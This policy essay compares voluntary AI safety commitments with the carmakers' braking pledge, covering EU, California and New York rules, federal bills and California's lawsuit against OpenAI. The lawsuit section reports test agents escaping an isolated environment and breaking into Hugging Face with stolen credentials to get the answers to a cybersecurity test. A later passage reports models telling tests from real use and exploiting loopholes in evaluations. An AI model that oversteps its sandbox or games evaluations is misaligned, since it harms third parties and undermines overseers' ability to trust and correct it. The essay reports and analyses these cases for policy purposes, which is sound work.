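For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to fix problems or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could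 be fined €600 million, which is hundreds of times the maximum California can seek for one violation.

The AI Office has had these powers for only four months and may struggle to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, wanted the office to use its powers more actively. He complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July. The office has since opened channels for complaints and a confidential one for whistleblowers, which may help its small team decide where to look.

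The EU has also postponed the act's rules for AI in certain high-risk uses until December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The duties on the most capable models kept their original dates.

### New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires registration with a new state office, which opened its online portal on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law.

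| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
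| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York fine amounts come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The fines are still modest for companies of this size, but the state is preparing to enforce the act. Its attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

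### How likely is a federal rule?

On 29 September 2026, the day President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any one senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The episode therefore doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

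Another draft Senate bill would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Talks on it had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

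The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. Most of the serious federal proposals have included it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk under uniform national standards. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the act.

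A federal law that pre-empted state rules could strengthen regulation by requiring independent audits, which would fill the largest gap in SB 53. But if it replaced the state rules with little, the companies' safety frameworks would be as voluntary as they were in 2024. California's lawmakers wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to differing state laws. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and the White House prefers voluntary terms. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour a light-touch law. Even lawmakers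 who want a law may not agree on its scope. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that seemingly minor differences over definitions have often held up legislation.

Dario Amodei asked for much more in his November essay. Besides a compulsory wait between models, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

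Sacks has a point about cost. A company with billions in revenue can absorb the expense of resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic already does some of what the plan would require of everyone. But a compulsory wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. A simpler explanation for the proposal is that a company already paying for safety wants its rivals to pay too, and a law is the surest way to make them. The plan could be good policy even if it suits Anthropic, so the accusation does not settle whether Congress should adopt it.

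A strict federal rule looks unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless a serious accident changes his mind. A milder one, with audits and pre-emption of state laws, is more plausible because both parties and some companies would get something from it. But it would be a weak threat, because *R*, the cost of the rule to a company in the economic models, would be low, and could even be negative if one federal law replaced several state ones. For now, companies have more reason to worry about the EU, state governments and the courts.

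### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

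California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. It has since published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

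Bonta relies on two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It lets the state treat a safety promise as a statement to customers, which can be deceptive if untrue. If that argument succeeds, a voluntary commitment could carry legal consequences even where no AI law mentions it. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The nuisance claim looks harder to prove because the known damage was mostly to one company, so California will have to persuade the court that OpenAI's way of developing models endangers the public more widely.

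The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by both for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and the court to order changes in how it operates. The ordered changes could matter more than the money, since SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework.

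The case also exposes a gap in SB 53's reporting duty. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on the catastrophic scale, and the break-in apparently caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face break-in meets those conditions. Many of the other alleged incidents may not have qualified, in which case OpenAI could have kept them from the state without breaking that part of the law. Regulators would get more information, and get it earlier, if incident reports also covered near misses.

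### Why these laws came faster than the braking rule

SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in January 2026, about a year and seven months after companies promised them in Seoul and less than eleven months after the deadline the companies had set themselves. New York will follow a year later. For automatic braking, the federal rule's current compliance date is more than thirteen years after the pledge, and it will be more than fifteen years after if NHTSA's latest delay takes effect.

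California moved quickly partly because, unlike NHTSA, it did not treat the promise as a reason to wait. The promise also helped, since lawmakers could require a document that most leading companies already had. The carmakers' promise of side airbags had helped NHTSA in the same way.

The other reason is that SB 53 requires much less than FMVSS 127. NHTSA had to specify a test, show that carmakers could pass it and defend the result against their objections. California avoided that work by letting each company choose its own standard, after the governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill. The EU did impose its own duties. The Commission first proposed them in April 2021, before any of the joint promises, and more than five years passed before it could enforce those that apply to the most capable models.

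## Which AI promises resemble the braking pledge

Frontier AI companies have promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their models, and to stop developing a model that is too dangerous. Rewarding outsiders is inexpensive, and anyone can check whether a company runs such a programme, but stopping development could make a company lose its lead. The table therefore rates seven AI promises separately on the conditions that helped carmakers keep the braking pledge, and these ratings are judgments. The column on rivals covers whether nearly all of them have joined, which matters most when a company that acts alone loses business.

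| Promise | Benefit to the company | Cost | Can outsiders count it? | Ground lost if rivals refuse | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Braking pledge* | *Safety awards, sales* | *Low* | *Yes, by company and year* | *Little* | *Weak for most of the period* |
| Publish a report with each model | Informs business customers | Low | Yes | Little | Strong, already law in California |
| Pay for reports of flaws | Cheap security testing | Low | Yes | None | Weak |
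| Label AI-made content | Some public trust | Low to moderate | Partly | Some | Some, mainly in the EU |
| Hire an auditor | Reassures customers and officials | Low for a large company | The hiring, but not the quality | Little | Some, from bills in Congress |
| Secure model weights | Protects its main product | High | Hardly | Some | Some, mainly in the EU |
| Hold back a model | Reputation | High | Only if they know the model exists | A lot | Weak outside the EU |
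| Pause training | Reputation, time for repairs | High | Hardly | A lot | Almost none |

### Cheap promises that outsiders can count

Of the AI promises, publishing a report with each new model most resembles fitting AEB. A report costs very little compared with training, and anyone can count the models released without one. A willing company could also have kept most of the other 2023 commitments, since Wang and colleagues gave at least one company full marks on six of the eight.

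A promise to pay for reports of flaws is almost as close to the braking pledge, because the company pays only when someone finds a flaw. But recording only whether a company has such a programme makes one that offers tiny rewards or excludes the company's AI models look better than it is. Outsiders would learn more from yearly figures for flaws reported and fixed.

Labelling AI-made images and sound is more like pedestrian AEB, because it mainly protects people other than the customer. A user who wants to pass off a fake photograph as real will look for a tool that doesn't mark its output. Still, a company can measure the share of its images that carry a mark, and outsiders can check the figure if the company gives them a detector.

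It is easy to count the companies that have hired an auditor, but this reveals little about the quality of the audits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

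Evaluators' independence is also a problem. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita pointed out in *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna* (2026) that Faculty depends on Anthropic in two ways. Anthropic pays for its work, and Faculty's owner, Accenture, buys Anthropic's services and runs a joint unit with it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them. IIHS also gets its money from an industry with a stake in the results, but insurers have reason to want hard tests because they lose money when cars crash, whereas an evaluator that depends on fees from the company it evaluates has no funder with that incentive.

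Anthropic also works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, which is more than the accord requires, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

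### Promises that cost a company its lead

A company has a strong interest in protecting its model weights from ordinary thieves. It has less interest in paying for defences that would stop a foreign intelligence service, because those cost far more and slow down its researchers, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Weight security therefore has some of the private benefit that helped the braking pledge, but it is much harder for outsiders to see, because companies have to keep the details of their defences secret.

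A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it can still use the model in its own research. If it pauses training, it also loses time to its rivals. Promises to do either lose much of their effect if rivals keep training and releasing models.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI models more capable. Moving faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out what all three have at stake. Each company counts only its own share of that loss, so each moves faster than the three would choose together.

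| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows almost to a stop | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three | 0.06% | 6% |

In Gan's model, one company's restraint reduces risk only 27 percent as much as the common rule does. The starting figure of 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also makes each company pick one speed and keep it, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The finding that a common rule reduces risk more than one company's restraint is more believable, because a rival that sees one company stop still wants to win.

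The 2026 White House accord sets no limit on speed, and the model suggests why it may do little to slow companies down. Suppose the accord's audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. In the model, the companies would respond by raising capability research to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. The model is stylised, since this split would leave no computing power for customers, but it illustrates how companies could keep a promise to be more careful without going slower.

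Companies sometimes slow down on their own. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. A company can accept this more easily when it needs the time to repair its own models. Getting rivals to commit to the same is harder, and their public agreement requires nothing of them until the details are settled. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but said the details still needed work.

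### Where the comparison breaks down

In 2016 carmakers could adopt a braking test that IIHS had already used for two years. There is no agreed test for whether an AI model is safe enough. Cotra, who works on outside investigations at METR, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that scientists outside the companies can help develop standards.

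*Who Can Say No?* describes Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct from September, under which its models must never resist shutdown or hide their reasoning from human auditors. The aims are clear, but compliance is hard to verify because a test can only catch a model breaking such a rule, not show that it never will.

AI models can also make the tests less reliable. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that testing models before release has become harder because they more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An AEB system, by contrast, doesn't brake better on IIHS's track just because it is being tested. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them.

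The promises also keep changing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks. Companies made material changes to 306 existing commitments, and in 230 cases (75 percent) they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. They also added 173 new ones. If every addition counts as an improvement, the share of changes for the worse falls to 48 percent, which is a fairer summary of the overall direction.

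The companies were less open about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. When they published accounts of their revisions, they failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu coded the changes with the help of AI models and no other person checked the coding independently, so the exact percentages could shift. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its thresholds. An auditor who works only from the latest text will judge the company against its weakened promises.

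*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI promises generally work this way, because the companies define safety, judge themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing how companies run their models after training, and rates self-regulation the weakest. Some of the checks it considers are meaningless without a verifier that outsiders trust. The rating assumes that no independent body certifies the companies, so the accord's auditors could strengthen self-regulation if they earn that trust.

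The people at risk are also different. A driver who buys AEB gets much of the benefit, so IIHS's ratings could help sell it. If an AI model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, and they could not have protected themselves by choosing a model with a better safety rating.

The braking pledge covered almost every new car sold in the United States, and a carmaker elsewhere could undermine it only by selling cars there. The AI accord leaves out Chinese developers, some of whom release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the copies back. Any promise to withhold a dangerous ability is therefore weaker once an open-weight model has it.

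Openness may also reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, if every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, none can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, so this is mostly a theoretical possibility.

If the braking pledge had failed, NHTSA would still have had time to write a rule, and people would have kept driving cars no worse than before. Wildeford makes a similar point in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, using the example of a dam that burst in Pennsylvania in 1911, killing 78 people and leading to the state's first dam safety law. Lawmakers can learn from a local disaster, but a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to learn from it. Most AI failures will be much smaller than that, and a promise followed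 by a rule could still work for those, so the argument is strongest against relying on promises for the worst risks.

### What favours promises for AI

AI has an advantage over the car industry because fewer companies need to agree. The accord needed six signatures, while the braking pledge needed twenty. With so few companies, any departure is obvious and could change what the others do, so free riding is harder to hide. Their leaders can also meet in one room, although antitrust law limits what they may agree to there.

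Rules can go out of date before they bind anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof leave people unprotected. The training thresholds in California's and the EU's laws don't count the computing power a model uses while it answers, although developers increasingly rely on that computing power to improve results. A company could change its own framework to account for this in a few weeks.

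Wildeford also sees promises as a normal step towards regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and by the time the government made many of them compulsory, lawmakers could see which ones worked. Promises can also have legal force without a new law. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a practice that most developers adopt can become the standard for those that don't. But Wildeford doubts that AI leaves enough time for this process, which took decades in aviation. Companies can also back out, as Google did when it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

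*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models companies racing to dominate a field. In the model, penalising every company that takes risks can leave society worse off, because some risks are worth taking. When the race is short, society does better if companies can choose whether to make a binding promise and are penalised only for breaking it. This supports SB 53 more than the accord, because only SB 53 penalises broken promises.

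### Predictions for 2027

If the braking pledge is a good guide, AI companies will keep their easy, measurable promises roughly on time, but will keep the demanding ones only briefly or in ways outsiders can't check. The odds below are rough judgments.

| Prediction | Date | Odds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five of the six accord companies hire an outside auditor on time | 31 December 2026 | 90% | Two or more miss the date, or haven't named an auditor by the end of January |
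| The audits differ widely. At least one company lets its auditor publish a detailed report, and at least two do not | 31 December 2027 | 80% | Five or six companies allow detailed reports, or none does |
| At most one accord company publishes how many people can copy its model weights | 31 December 2027 | 90% | Two or more publish the number |
| Anthropic resumes general release of new frontier models | 30 June 2027 | 85% | It is still holding them back after that date |
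| No two competing developers pause training for 30 days or more with outside verification, unless a law requires it | 31 December 2027 | 90% | Two of them do |
| Most material changes to existing commitments in safety frameworks weaken, remove or relocate them, by Zhu's method | Revisions published in 2027 | 75% | Half or fewer do |

If companies hire their auditors on time, that will only weakly support the comparison with braking, because almost any theory predicts that a rich company will sign a contract it promised the president it would sign. If they miss the date, the comparison is too optimistic even about easy promises. The predictions about model weights and pauses are better tests. If rivals start to match each other's pauses without a law, reputation or fear of an accident matters more to them than it did to carmakers, and governments could reasonably rely on promises for more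 than the cheap measures.

If Anthropic ends its pause on releases, outsiders will need its filters' test results from before and after to tell whether it kept its word or gave in to competition.

Government pressure could change several of these odds. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the White House's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents and has a 120-day deadline in early 2027. If the task force also demanded that companies publish their audits, the reports would probably become more alike. That would be evidence for the effect of a regulatory threat, which the braking pledge mostly lacked.

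### An AI promise written like the braking pledge

An AI pledge on outside testing could copy the form of the carmakers' letters, with one measure, one threshold, one date and public figures for each company:

> An outside evaluator will test at least 95 percent of the new frontier models that the company releases in 2028, spending ten working days on each before its release. The evaluator will publish its own report on each tested model within 30 days after release. The company will file the number of models released and the number tested in a public docket in February 2028 and February 2029.

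"Frontier model" could mean any model above California's training threshold, so that nobody has to negotiate a new definition. The first filing would cover 2027 and show where each company started. The second would cover the target year, with results like these invented ones:

| Company | Models released in 2028 | Tested, with a published report | Share | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 100% | Yes |
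| B | 12 | 11 | 92% | No |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0% | No |

A company that releases fewer than 20 models in the year can't skip any and still reach 95 percent, since 18 out of 19 falls just short. Every company would have to report for the target year, even if it had reached the threshold early. This rule would close a gap in the braking pledge. Models that a company uses only internally would need a separate count. Otherwise a good overall figure could hide a failure to test them, as it hid the lack of AEB in General Motors' heavy pickups.

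The evaluator's report should count only if it states what the company redacted and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material. METR already had the right to disclose this at Anthropic, so other companies could hardly claim it is impossible. A company might still choose a lenient evaluator, but publishing the methods and evidence would let other scientists notice, which is one reason Cotra wants them published.

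Like the 10 mph braking test, this pledge sets a low bar. A company could keep it and still release a model that did badly in every test. The pledge would secure wide coverage and a public record that a regulator could later use to set a minimum result. Companies would probably be willing to sign, because the delay is only ten working days and is the same for every signatory.

The same form suits some other promises, such as marking 95 percent of AI-made images or fixing 95 percent of serious reported flaws within a month. It doesn't yet suit a promise to stop training a dangerous model, because the companies would first have to agree on what result should make them stop.
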